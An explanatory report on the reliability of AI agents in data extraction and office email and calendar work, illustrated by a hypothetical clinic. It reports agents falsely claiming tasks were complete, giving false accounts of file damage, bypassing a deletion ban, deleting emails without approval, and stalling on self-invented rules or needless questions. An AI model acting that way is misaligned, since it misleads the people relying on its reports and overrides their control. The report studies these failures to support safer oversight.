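Software often has to convert a form or PDF to text before a model can copy a value from it. If the conversion loses the value, no model can find it. Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026), in *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, used Llama models to look for 13 features, such as a data-sharing statement, in 303 medical articles. People found ORCID identifiers, which are ID numbers for researchers, in 120 of the articles, but the models found almost none. This is probably because the journals put these numbers behind an icon next to the author's name, so the text given to the models didn't include them.

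In the same study, only 483 of 862 supplementary files gave usable text, and many of the rest were scanned pages or tables saved as images. When a model gave no valid answer, the program entered a preset default. This keeps a database tidy but makes a failed reading look just like a real finding, which could be dangerous at a clinic if the default were "no allergies".

Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, review earlier studies of extracting data from research papers. In one study, GPT-4 was 68.8% accurate when software extracted the text from PDFs and 100% accurate when people selected the relevant text by hand. The people selecting the text also did much of the searching for the model, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of PDF conversion alone.

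Handwriting adds the problem of unclear characters. The scanner in the Danish study stopped for help with these, but a language model that reads an image may give its best guess instead. The record may then show a 7, with no sign that the mark could also be a 1.

Models also invent values instead of reporting that they are missing, as they did for 5.2% of outcome values in a study cited by Gong and colleagues. At the clinic, a patient might leave the year out of her date of birth and the agent might make one up.

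Error rates vary with the type of value and the document. The figures below come from different models and tests, so they give only a rough idea of the range.

| Type of value | Model | Share wrong | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details in text | GPT-5 | 2.1% | Goh and Mueller |
| Details in financial texts | GPT-5 | 5.1% | Goh and Mueller |
| Simple facts in research papers, such as participants' characteristics | Various | About 10–20% | Gong and colleagues |
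| Data from automatically converted PDFs | GPT-4 | 31.2% | Gong and colleagues |

These error rates are all well above the human rate for copying from a form, but the tasks are closer to searching a medical record, where people also make far more errors. Information in a standard place is easier to extract. Vinatier and colleagues' models did well at extracting funding statements, which tend to use similar wording, and badly at identifying whether authors had shared their computer code.

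### When the answer key is wrong

An AI error rate depends on the human answers that researchers compare it with. Vinatier and colleagues took considerable care over theirs. Students extracted every item twice, independently, and an expert settled the disagreements. The expert later rechecked some of the labels against the articles after seeing the models' results, and found these errors:

| Item | Labels rechecked | Human labels wrong |
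|---|---|---|
| Data sharing | 66 | 21 (32%) |
| Reporting guidelines | 60 | 10 (17%) |
| Registration of the study in advance | 55 | 10 (18%) |

The researchers chose items on which the models had done poorly and focused on cases where model and label disagreed, so these figures are not error rates for the whole set. If all the other data-sharing labels were right, the error rate for that item would be 21 in 303, or 6.9%. The recheck would also have missed any mistake that the people and the model both made.

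If the label for a yes-or-no question is wrong, a model that disagrees with it is right. An organization that uses its existing records to check an agent could therefore count some of the agent's corrections as errors. It should check the original document whenever the agent and the records disagree, and also for a random sample of cases where they agree.

Many of the wrong labels came from different ideas of what counted as sharing data, not from carelessness. A patient number leaves less room for interpretation, but it can still be copied from the wrong person's record if two people's names are confused.

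### Names

No calculation can show that a name is right. If two patients are called Anna Larsen, the name is a valid entry whichever one the agent chooses. To tell them apart, the agent needs another detail, such as a date of birth, which must come from the patient's message rather than from the record the agent has already chosen.

Variant spellings make the search harder. A clinic may have registered a patient called Müller as Mueller or Muller. Names from other scripts often have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so the same Russian name can appear as Yulia, Julia or Iuliia. If the agent searches for an exact match, it may miss the patient and create a duplicate record. A looser search finds more spellings but also more of the wrong people, such as Anna Larson when the caller is Anna Larsen.

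Names in voicemails and phone calls are even harder. Larsen and Larson can sound the same, so even a perfect recording doesn't show which spelling is right. Speech recognition software generally relies partly on how likely a word is, so it may replace a rare name with a common one that sounds similar. A caller can spell her name aloud, but "m" and "n" are easy to confuse on a poor line.

These errors probably affect people more often if their names are rare in a system's training data or have several spellings. In an English-language system, that would include many people from immigrant families. The size of the difference is unclear. PRIMETIME covers only dates, and most of Vinatier and colleagues' questions had yes-or-no answers. Goh and Mueller's 2.1% for personal details is an average, so the rate could be much higher for some groups.

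A clinic could test how well its agent handles names by giving it the same request many times and changing only the patient's name. The test should include common and rare names, names with several spellings, and pairs of patients with nearly identical names. For phone calls, the test would also need speakers with different accents, since an accent can cause errors even when the name is common.

### What tools can fix

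Many date errors disappear if the model leaves the calculation to ordinary software. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a date calculator with three functions, which add days to a date, count the days between two dates and find the weekday of a date. The model only has to choose the function and supply the right dates.

Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, used invented clinic notes to test a system that divides the work between a trained model and fixed rules. The model finds each medical test and the phrase that says when it is due, and the rules then turn "in 2 weeks" into 14 days. Results were scored by F1, which combines the share of answers given that are right with the share of correct answers found, and has a maximum of 1. The system scored 0.997 on types of medical test it had seen in training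 and 0.986 on new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had to produce the dates itself, scored about 0.53 on both, even though it usually identified the medical test correctly.

Part of that gap may come from how the answers were marked. The marking rules count a month as 30 days, but two calendar months last 59 to 62 days, so a sensible calendar date could be marked wrong. Other errors were plainly the model's, such as when GPT-4o-mini gave a date 304 days in the past for "in approximately two months". Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with a calculator would make up most of the difference.

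Rule-based programs are much worse than language models at interpreting dates. In PRIMETIME, the best of six date-reading programs interpreted only 36% of the messy dates correctly, compared with at least 89% for GPT-5. *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications* (2026) likewise found GPT-4o better than a rule-based program at interpreting time expressions that someone had already marked in the text. The program sometimes mistook a length of time, such as "13 years", for a calendar year. It therefore makes sense for the model to interpret the words and the software to do the sums. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by having a model turn a time expression into a short program, which a computer then runs to get the date.

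Further training is another option, but the improvement may not carry over to real requests, whereas a calculator's arithmetic doesn't depend on how a request is worded. Gaere and von Wangenheim trained small models to add 250 days almost perfectly, but the training and test questions came from the same generator. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, a trained version of Mistral 7B got 81.4% of the computer-generated questions right and only 45.2% of the realistic ones.

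The way software presents dates to a model can also affect its accuracy. Shutler (2026), in *Why LLMs get dates and times wrong (and how to fix it)*, describes an agent built by his scheduling company, Cronofy. The agent received free slots as UTC timestamps and sometimes chose the wrong day when a user asked for "Thursday at eleven". The developers added a label such as "Thursday at 11am" next to each timestamp, so the model no longer had to convert between them. Shutler reports that this worked but gives no error rates.

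A contact lookup does for names what a calculator does for arithmetic. The agent searches the patient database and uses the email address stored there instead of writing one itself, which prevents invented or misspelled addresses. The lookup should return every match, or at least the number of matches, because an agent that sees only one of two Anna Larsens has no reason to ask which is meant. The lookup can't correct an outdated address in the database.

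A fixed list of values works similarly for fields such as doctor, room or type of visit. The agent can't enter a doctor who doesn't exist, but it can still choose the wrong one. The list also has to cover what people ask for. When Laufer and colleagues looked at 20 real medical notes, only 19 of the 48 follow-up items fitted their system's list. Without an "other" option, an agent may force requests that don't fit into the nearest category and create a silent error.

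None of these tools can settle a request that has two reasonable meanings. A date calculator will correctly work out the date of "next Tuesday" for whichever meaning the model gives it. But software can help the agent notice the ambiguity by calculating both dates and stopping if they differ. *Insights into the Dialogue Processing of VERBMOBIL* describes a similar check for impossible dates. When Verbmobil, a speech translation system from the 1990s, detected "31 April", it suggested a more plausible date and waited for the speaker to accept or reject it. The clinic's agent could ask, "Do you mean Tuesday 13 April or Tuesday 20 April?" If it asked "Do you mean next Tuesday?", the patient could say yes while meaning a different day from the agent.

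## Tests of AI on whole email and calendar tasks

An agent with a date calculator and a contact lookup can still make mistakes, such as moving an appointment that the patient only asked about, or booking the right slot but never sending the confirmation. To find such errors, researchers give an agent a simulated office with an inbox, a calendar and other records, then check what it changed.

The results of three tests of this kind from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, the best model completed 97.7% of the tasks. In another, the best model passed 33.5%. In the third, 17 models carried out thousands of tasks and got about half of them fully right.

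### Clear requests in a simulated office

WorkBench, the test that Styles and Miller reran in June 2026, simulates an office with 300 calendar events, 500 emails, 200 customer records, 300 project tasks and 500 records of website traffic. The agent receives one written request and has 26 tools and up to 20 steps to fulfil it. Software then compares the final state of the records with the correct state, so the agent can take any route and fix its own mistakes along the way.

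Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, causing harmful side effects in 1.9% of the 690 tasks, or about 13. Four of the 24 models caused them in more than 30% of tasks. The last column of the table shows tasks with harmful side effects as a share of all the tasks a model failed.

| Model | Completed | Harmful side effects | Share of failures that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | 81% |
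| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 2.5% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 16.7% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.0% | 18.1% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 38.3% | 44.3% | 72% |

The strongest models do less damage because they fail less often, but their remaining failures are no milder than those of weaker models. About 13 of Fable 5's 16 failures were harmful, so Styles and Miller's own figures don't support their conclusion that the strongest agents now "fail almost entirely in harmless ways".

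The 1.9% is also imprecise. If the tasks were independent, 13 harmful cases in 690 would fit a true rate from about 1.1% to 3.2%. But Styles and Miller built ten tasks from each of 69 templates, so the tasks are not independent, and two difficult templates could account for all 13 cases.

Styles and Miller report that the leading models no longer make some errors that were common in 2024, such as booking the wrong calendar slot or updating the wrong event. Models also used to invent email addresses by copying the pattern of an example in a tool's instructions. They now look the address up, although GPT-5.5 still wrote to a made-up "example" address once.

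Most of the remaining failures are errors of reasoning or searching, such as booking a meeting when the condition for booking it was false, or treating five search results as the complete list. In another task, the agent had to act if the number of engaged users had grown by a larger percentage than the average visit length had. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the percentage growth in users with the visit length itself, rather than with its percentage growth. A date calculator or contact lookup would not prevent any of these errors.

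There are two reasons to think real offices would see more failures. A real inbox holds thousands of old messages and a real calendar holds years of events, so the right one is harder to find. The tasks and answers have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Styles and Miller kept no private tasks for measuring how much this affects the results.

Fairer marking also accounts for part of the improvement since 2024, when the best model completed 43% of tasks. For example, one old task was to postpone a meeting by two hours, which would have broken the office's rule that no meeting ends after 18:00, yet any model that refused failed the task. After Styles and Miller corrected such faults, the same GPT-4 model's score rose from 49% to 57%.

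### Successful tool calls and failed tasks

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model set-ups on 206 tasks in a smaller simulated office with 65 emails, 15 calendar events and 15 contacts. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 69 tasks (33.5%), although only four of its 1,170 tool calls failed. A tool call counts as successful if the software accepts it, even if it puts an appointment on the wrong day. An organization that only watches for error messages would therefore have seen almost no sign of the failed tasks.

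Success varied greatly with the kind of task. Sonnet 4.5 passed 8 of 9 tasks about folders and 11 of 15 about writing or changing messages, but only 2 of 12 about writing to the calendar. With so few calendar tasks, the true pass rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 45%.

Several faults in the test also make its scores hard to interpret:

- *Missing tools.* The agents had no tools for task boards, the staff directory or contact groups, although some tasks needed them. Another 30 tasks concerned a different user, but the agent always got the same person's mailbox.
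- *Calendar faults.* The software dropped half-hours from event times, so four of the 15 events had no length at all. An agent looking for a free slot could see free time where the marking scheme expected a meeting.
- *A frozen inbox.* The list of messages always showed the original mailbox. If an agent moved an email and looked again, the email could still appear in its old place.
- *Marking by AI.* A language model marked all or part of most tasks, from shortened records of what the agent did. Singh and colleagues did not compare its marks with human ones, and 43 tasks had no other check.
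- *Faulty fixed checks.* One check was meant to find any percentage in the answer, but it searched for the code that describes a percentage. No sensible answer could pass.

On one task, Sonnet 4.5 had to sort messages into three new folders. It created them and moved some messages, then listed the inbox again, created the same folders a second time, and was still reading messages when it reached the limit of 15 rounds. The frozen inbox may have caused this failure. All six fixed checks still passed, because they tested only whether the folders existed and whether certain messages had moved.

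The marking model also ran on the same service as the model labelled GPT-5, so it may have marked its own answers. If so, this doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5 much, since it came last with 20.9%.

Missing tools don't explain the low scores. When Singh and colleagues excluded the 54 tasks that the agents could not properly attempt, Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell to 28.3%. But the remaining tasks were a different mix, so this doesn't show how the model would have done with the right tools. They also ran each set-up only once, so small differences between models mean little.

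The 33.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent fails at office work. The gap between the success rates for tool calls and whole tasks is more reliable. Even if half of Sonnet 4.5's 137 failures were marking errors, the model would still have failed a third of all tasks, while almost all its tool calls succeeded.

Many of these failures changed nothing in the office. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each failed 71 tasks without calling a single tool, so they sent no emails and moved no appointments. Some of their answers on these tasks may have been refusals and others guesses.

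### Finding the work as well as doing it

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, tested agents that must find the work themselves, whereas in the first two tests somebody tells the agent what to do. The agent reads an employee's email, chats, calendar and files, lists the open jobs, and then carries out each one in a separate session. The researchers ran 17 models three times on 120 tasks, spread over 94 simulated working days of 44 employees. They used fixed rules to compare the agent's changes with the correct result.

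The models found and carried out 4,943 tasks, with these outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| Fully correct | 49.8% |
| Stopped to ask, or reported a block | 17.9% |
| Right target, but wrong or incomplete content | 15.0% |
| Wrong record, audience or channel | 10.2% |
| Claimed the work was done without making a relevant change | 5.3% |
| Other errors | 1.9% |

The share of wrong records, audiences and channels covers much more than misdirected messages. It also includes errors that gave no information to a stranger. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly worked out which computing jobs had failed and why, but reported this by chat when the request was for an email. It had left out the words "by email" when it added the task to its list. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 shared a document with one colleague but not with the three outside contacts who also needed it.

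Chen and colleagues don't say how many of the 10.2% exposed something or changed a record that the agent should have left alone. Some of the 15.0% with wrong content could also do harm, for instance if a manager acts on the agent's wrong recommendation.

The models also listed 1,663 jobs that were not theirs to do. In 60% of these cases someone had already answered the request, and in 28% the request was for a colleague. Opus 5.5 listed 12 such jobs per run and Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 127. These mistakes caused no harm in the test, because the agents only carried out jobs that matched one of the 120 real tasks. The results understate the harm, because in a working clinic the agent might write to Anna Larsen about a request that the receptionist had settled the day before.

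### Why the scores differ

The tests used different models, but this explains little of the difference in results, because several models were used in more than one test. The AutoBuddy column shows average credit, which includes partial credit and counts a task the agent never found as zero.

| Model | WorkBench | EmailBench | AutoBuddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 27.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 25.7% | 52.2% |
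| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | – | 52.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | – | 23.4% |

Singh and colleagues could not confirm which public versions their model labels refer to, but a drop from about 95% to 28% is far too large to be explained by a difference between versions of GPT-5.5.

What the agent has to work out matters more. A WorkBench request is an explicit instruction with one correct result. In AutoBuddy, the agent must first notice the request among others that are finished or irrelevant, then work out who should receive the result and in what form. Opus 4.8 missed about 19 of the 120 tasks per run and scored only 62.5% of the available credit on those it found.

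Flaws in the tests widen the gap. Models that have seen the WorkBench answers would score too high, while a model that behaves sensibly in EmailBench can fail because of a faulty calendar or check. The 97.7% is also the best model's score on WorkBench, while the 49.8% is an average of strong and weak models on EmailBench. The 24 models in WorkBench completed about 74% of tasks on average.

The models also rank differently in the two tests, with Opus 4.8 slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 in WorkBench but well behind it in AutoBuddy. The clinic could not safely use either ranking to choose an agent, and would do better to test the candidates on a few hundred of its own past requests.

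### When an agent stops to ask

The models in AutoBuddy differed most in how often they stopped to ask a question or reported that they could not go on. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 41.0% of the tasks it attempted, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 7.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol found more of the tasks than any other model but ranked seventh overall because it left so many unfinished.

If the clinic's agent handled 100 requests a day, staff would get 41 interruptions a day from GPT-6.1 Sol at these rates and about seven from Opus 5.5. At two minutes each, they would spend 82 minutes a day answering questions with GPT-6.1 Sol and about 15 with Opus 5.5. Staff would still have to look for errors in Opus 5.5's work, since it earned 73.9% of the available credit on the tasks it found.

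Some of the questions were clearly unnecessary. In three tasks that involved summarizing a list of business risks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked for more material every time, while Opus 5.5 got full marks in all nine attempts with the same material.

Other questions were more reasonable. In one case that Chen and colleagues describe, a manager made two requests on the same day. She asked by email for every unsent invoice of at least 1,500 to be sent, whatever its due date, and asked in chat for every overdue unsent invoice with a positive balance to be sent. GPT-6 Luna took these for conflicting rules, asked which one applied, and sent nothing. Under the marking scheme, they were two separate jobs, and the model got no credit for either. A careful human assistant might well have asked too, since nobody can take back an invoice once the customer has read it.

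Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so asking a useful one could not help them. In an office, a ten-second reply might have let the agent finish the job. The agents also had advance permission for every change, so they never needed to ask for approval.

It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Sol's caution made the rest of its work more accurate. If the tasks on which it stopped earned no credit, it averaged about 93% of the available credit on the others, compared with 80% for Opus 5.5. But the risk summaries earned 20% each despite the stop. If that was typical of tasks on which a model stopped, the averages would be about 79% and 78%. GPT-6.1 Sol may also have stopped on the harder tasks, which would inflate its average on the rest.

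Asking matters most when a request is ambiguous. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks with built-in traps. The agents took an unauthorized action in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, for example by writing to an unintended recipient or changing more than the user had asked. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous tasks and 8.4% for the others. An agent that seldom asks may therefore save the clinic time on routine bookings but misinterpret an ambiguous date such as "next Tuesday".

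A model update can change how often an agent asks questions. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped to ask in 11.3% of its AutoBuddy tasks, so a clinic that switched from it to GPT-6.1 Sol could face three to four times as many questions, even if it changed nothing else.

### False reports of completion

When an agent asks a question, staff at least know that the job is unfinished, but a false report of completion hides that. In 5.3% of the tasks in AutoBuddy, the agent claimed to have finished without making any relevant change. The rate was highest for GPT-5.4-mini, at 27.5%, and the next highest was 14.8%.

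This can happen even when no tool fails. In one case, a manager asked an employee to add a review of current projects to a particular set of meeting notes. GPT-5.4-mini searched the employee's messages and found an old reply, "Sent this over already", from a different conversation that was already closed. It treated this as proof that the work was done and marked the task as verified without ever opening the notes.

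The 5.3% leaves out some false reports because Chen and colleagues put each task in only one category. If an agent emailed the wrong person and then said it had finished, they counted the task as a wrong-audience error, not a false report.

In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026), Toloka, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, reports on more than 75,000 runs by 18 models on about 1,000 business tasks. For 16 of the models, failed runs ended with a claim of success about as often as successful runs did, with a difference of less than five percentage points.

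Such a claim tells the user almost nothing. Let *c* be the share of tasks that an agent completes, *a* the chance that it says "done" after a success, and *b* the chance that it says "done" after a failure. The share of "done" messages that are true is then:

*ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, this is *c*. For an agent that completes 90% of its tasks, 90% of the "done" messages would be true, as the clinic would have expected without reading them.

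OpenAI's GPT models reported success in about 12% of their failed runs, while most other models did so in 28–45%. The GPT models also reported success less often when they had succeeded, so their lower rate does not reflect greater honesty about failure. Most of the models could have handed the task to a person but seldom did. According to de la Gueronniere, Claude models handed it over in 6–8% of their failed runs and GPT models in 1% or less.

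De la Gueronniere designed the test, and his company uses it to promote its services. He reports that removing tasks with disputed answers raised the best models' scores by 12 to 14 points. If the marking failed some correct runs, the true difference between successes and failures would be larger than it appears.

An independent test of web-browsing agents also found little value in their reports that a task was complete. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared 99–100% of their runs on the altered sites complete, but 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs complete, but 55% and 58% of those had still failed.

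In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. The researchers made the website confirm the return without recording it, and the agent reported the return complete without checking the order. Ordinary websites rarely give false confirmations, so an office should expect much lower failure rates than this test found. But the agent could have found the problem by opening one more page.

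Agents sometimes report success despite clear evidence that they failed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test that puts agents under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to delete old Gmail conversations. It used all its allowed searches, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every conversation that qualified.

Many tests give developers little reason to correct this. As *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out, an agent that invents a result often gets the same score as one that admits it failed, because both have the wrong answer. Some developers now look for the problem themselves. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in its recent model reports and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the faults it found in GPT-5.6.

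The simplest protection is to check the record rather than the agent's message. In one AutoBuddy task, Opus 5.5 sent an email, then opened the sent copy and read it. Ordinary software could make the same kind of check after every job, such as by confirming that Anna Larsen's appointment has moved. This would catch a job the agent never did, but not one it did for the wrong patient.

### Work that never gets done

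An agent can also fail by waiting. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems as personal assistants over simulated 60-day periods. Each system had to notice problems, such as an insurer demanding a payment the user had already made, and resolve them before a deadline. The systems succeeded in 23.6% to 61.6% of cases.

Missing information explains only some of the failures. In 49.5% of them, the agent had all the main facts before the deadline. xAI's Grok correctly recognized 50.2% of the problems in time but took a suitable step in only 28.0%. In one case, it found two conflicting records of a debt to a supplier but only made a note to keep watching.

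Agents also invented rules that held them back. Zhang and colleagues judged this to be the main problem in 18.9% of the failures they classified. After one agent's request was rejected, it saved a note that it must wait for another record before trying again. The rejection did not require this, but the agent read the note on later days and kept waiting. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave agents a note that wrongly banned them from contacting someone. The agents resumed their enquiries when the researchers corrected the note.

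Agents in Toloka's test also tended to do too little. In 86% of their mistakes about notifying a customer, they sent nothing. More generally, 74% of the errors in fields meant to alert a person, such as warnings and escalations, were failures to raise an alert.

Approval before action cannot catch these errors, because a receptionist can only approve or reject what the agent proposes. To find a message the agent never wrote, someone has to check the list of incoming requests for those without a result. Delay can also make a harmless failure irreversible. If the agent waits for a confirmation that nobody promised, Anna Larsen's Tuesday may pass before anyone notices.

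### Which figures measure harm

A test can count harmful side effects only if it checks more than the record the agent was supposed to change. The software described in *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) copies every table in the simulated office before and after the run and lists everything the agent added, deleted or altered. If an agent books the right meeting but also deletes somebody else's, the deletion appears on the list. According to the paper, an earlier test of customer-service agents could miss such damage because it compared only the intended result with the database.

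By this standard, the share of WorkBench tasks with harmful side effects, which ranged from 1.9% to 44.3%, measures harm directly. Even at the lowest rate, an agent that handled 200 requests each day would make about four wrong changes daily. The rate doesn't show how serious those changes would be, because an unnecessary meeting counts the same as a confidential email sent to a stranger.

The 15.2% in *Task Success Is Not Enough* also measures harm, although the traps make it higher than it would be in an ordinary inbox. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent also made a change that nobody had authorized, which completion rates don't capture. At the clinic, for example, Anna Larsen could get the right appointment while her cancelled slot goes to someone who never asked for it.

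EmailBench's 33.5% measures usefulness. Its checks mostly test whether the expected result exists, so a failed task may mean a wrong appointment or none. AutoBuddy's 17.9% for stopping or reporting a block also mainly measures usefulness, because the result is a delay and a few minutes of someone's time. Its figures for wrong targets and wrong content combine harmful errors with unhelpful ones.

False reports of completion don't fit neatly into either group. They change nothing in the calendar, but they remove the user's reason to check it. A receptionist can move an appointment herself in a minute if the AI says it couldn't, but if the AI wrongly reports that it did, she may first learn of the problem when the patient arrives on the wrong day.

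## Reports of errors and approvals in actual use

In actual use, people sometimes have to approve an agent's booking while the phone is ringing, and some turn off approval requests because they are a nuisance. Neither happened in the simulated offices. The evidence on actual use comes from publicly reported incidents, user surveys, and figures from companies that sell agents. Most of it comes from programming, where people have used agents longest.

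### Three errors that got past a check

In 2025, a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, linked the invitation to a summary in his medical record by Annie, an AI tool his doctors' practice used to process incoming documents. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis around that time, but the summary described chest pain and probable heart disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes and the doses of several drugs he did not take, and gave the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City", with an invented postcode.

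The practice required a person to review every summary before filing it. According to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service, the reviewer spotted the mistake and began to correct it, then got distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a one-off human error. Another health service employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. A programmed check that rejected non-existent postcodes could have stopped the distracted reviewer from saving the file.

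The patient assumed the letter was an administrative mistake. The next day, at a blood test he had already booked, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and they looked through his records together. He could ignore the invitation, but the false diagnosis was harder to undo because it had apparently reached the screening service.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost emails because her AI agent didn't ask for her approval before acting. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her own computer, to suggest which messages to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens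 a long conversation so that the model can keep working. She said the shortened version left out her instruction.

Yue saw the deletions on her phone but could not stop them from there, so she ran to the computer and shut the agent down. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails. Email services often keep deleted messages for a few weeks, but Windows Central does not say whether she recovered hers.

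Her rule was only a sentence in the conversation, and the agent always had permission to delete messages. If the software had blocked deletions until she clicked a button, the model could have lost the rule without deleting anything. The agent later wrote to her that it had saved a firm rule to ask first. A saved rule may survive compaction, but the model still has to follow it. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success there did not expose the problem. This is another reason to doubt results from small simulated offices.

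In *An Agentic Tale*, Lhotka (2026) uses the voice of his agent, RockBot, to recount a scheduling case in which approval would not have helped. The user wanted a meeting on 11 March to be at 16:00 Chicago time. RockBot replied that it had made the change and gave a reference number for the new event, but it had invented the number and had not changed the calendar. After the user complained, it sent the calendar tool the right date, time and time zone. The tool ignored the time zone, treated 16:00 as UTC, booked the meeting for 11:00 in Chicago and reported success. Further attempts failed the same way, and the user ended up with four wrong entries.

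Anyone asked to approve "11 March, 16:00, Chicago time" would rightly have said yes. The error arose afterwards, inside the tool, so it could be found only by checking the saved event. The user did so each time, and the agent eventually read the event back and worked out the cause. Deleting four calendar entries takes a minute if somebody notices the error before 11:00 on the day. Lhotka tells this minor story for entertainment, but both the time-zone error and the false report of completion also appear in tests.

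### What 290 reports of file damage have in common

Three cases cannot show which failures are common. The largest collection of reports concerns coding agents, which can read, change and delete files on the user's computer. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, gathered 290 public reports of such agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws.

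Of the 290 reports, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrations of an attack, and 83 describe weaknesses that had not yet caused any known harm. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels. Their figures below cover only the incidents and attacks, and leave out reports that lacked the relevant detail.

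| Question | Answer | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do next? | Carried on as if nothing was wrong | 68% |
| | Recognized the harm and apologized | 21% |
| | Gave a false account of what had happened | 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately | 83% |
| | Later | 10% |
| | Never | 8% |
| Could the user recover the files? | Easily | 31% |
| | With substantial effort | 29% |
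| | Only partly | 17% |
| | Not at all | 23% |

The 83% figure is almost certainly too high for agent errors in general, because people rarely report damage they haven't noticed. The cases that users never noticed come from security researchers and typically involve stolen passwords or keys. The recovery figures are probably too low, because people who can restore a file in seconds have little reason to write about it.

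In 28 of the 290 reports, the user's instruction dropped out of the agent's working text during a long session, as Yue's did. In 38, the agent still had the instruction but ignored it. Agents also chose the wrong action, such as deleting files that the user had asked them to archive.

Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned off the approval prompts. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. These two figures add up to 111, so at least six reports must involve both problems.

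In a typical uninformative prompt, the agent asks to run a script called setup.py. The script can do anything, despite its routine name, and the prompt does not list the files it will change. The office equivalent would be "Update appointment 4471?", which a receptionist cannot judge without opening the appointment. A better prompt would give the patient's name and date of birth, and the old and new times.

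The 105 reports do not prove that a careful user would have prevented the damage, because a report can have several causes. Zhong and colleagues also blame the software around the model in 218 reports and the model itself in 168. Some agents bypassed a ban on one deletion command by using another with the same effect.

They propose a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary copy until the user accepts them, so the user can review the actual changes instead of guessing what a command will do. In their tests on 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents found and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. A clinic could hold calendar changes in the same way, and emails too if the agent left them in the drafts folder until somebody had read them.

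### How people respond to approval requests

People switch prompts off partly because there are so many of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use of its agent Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission and would have interrupted the user under manual approval. At ten seconds each, the user would have spent two hours responding to them. An automated reviewer handled the 720 requests instead and rejected seven.

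Programmers describe the result in Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study that appeared in October. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and their habits varied widely:

- 47.7% believed that they read permission requests carefully.
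- 33.6% skimmed them.
- 20.6% approved them by default.
- 33.6% had become less careful over time.

One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Another said they would not read anything with three hours left before a deadline. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. That is sensible, but it would not help people catch a wrong date in a request that looks routine.

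The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and they may well overstate how careful they are. In the same survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described partial or no understanding.

Company records avoid this problem because they count clicks. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. It also reports that 62% of users had either bypassed the prompts or told the program to stop asking about a type of command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

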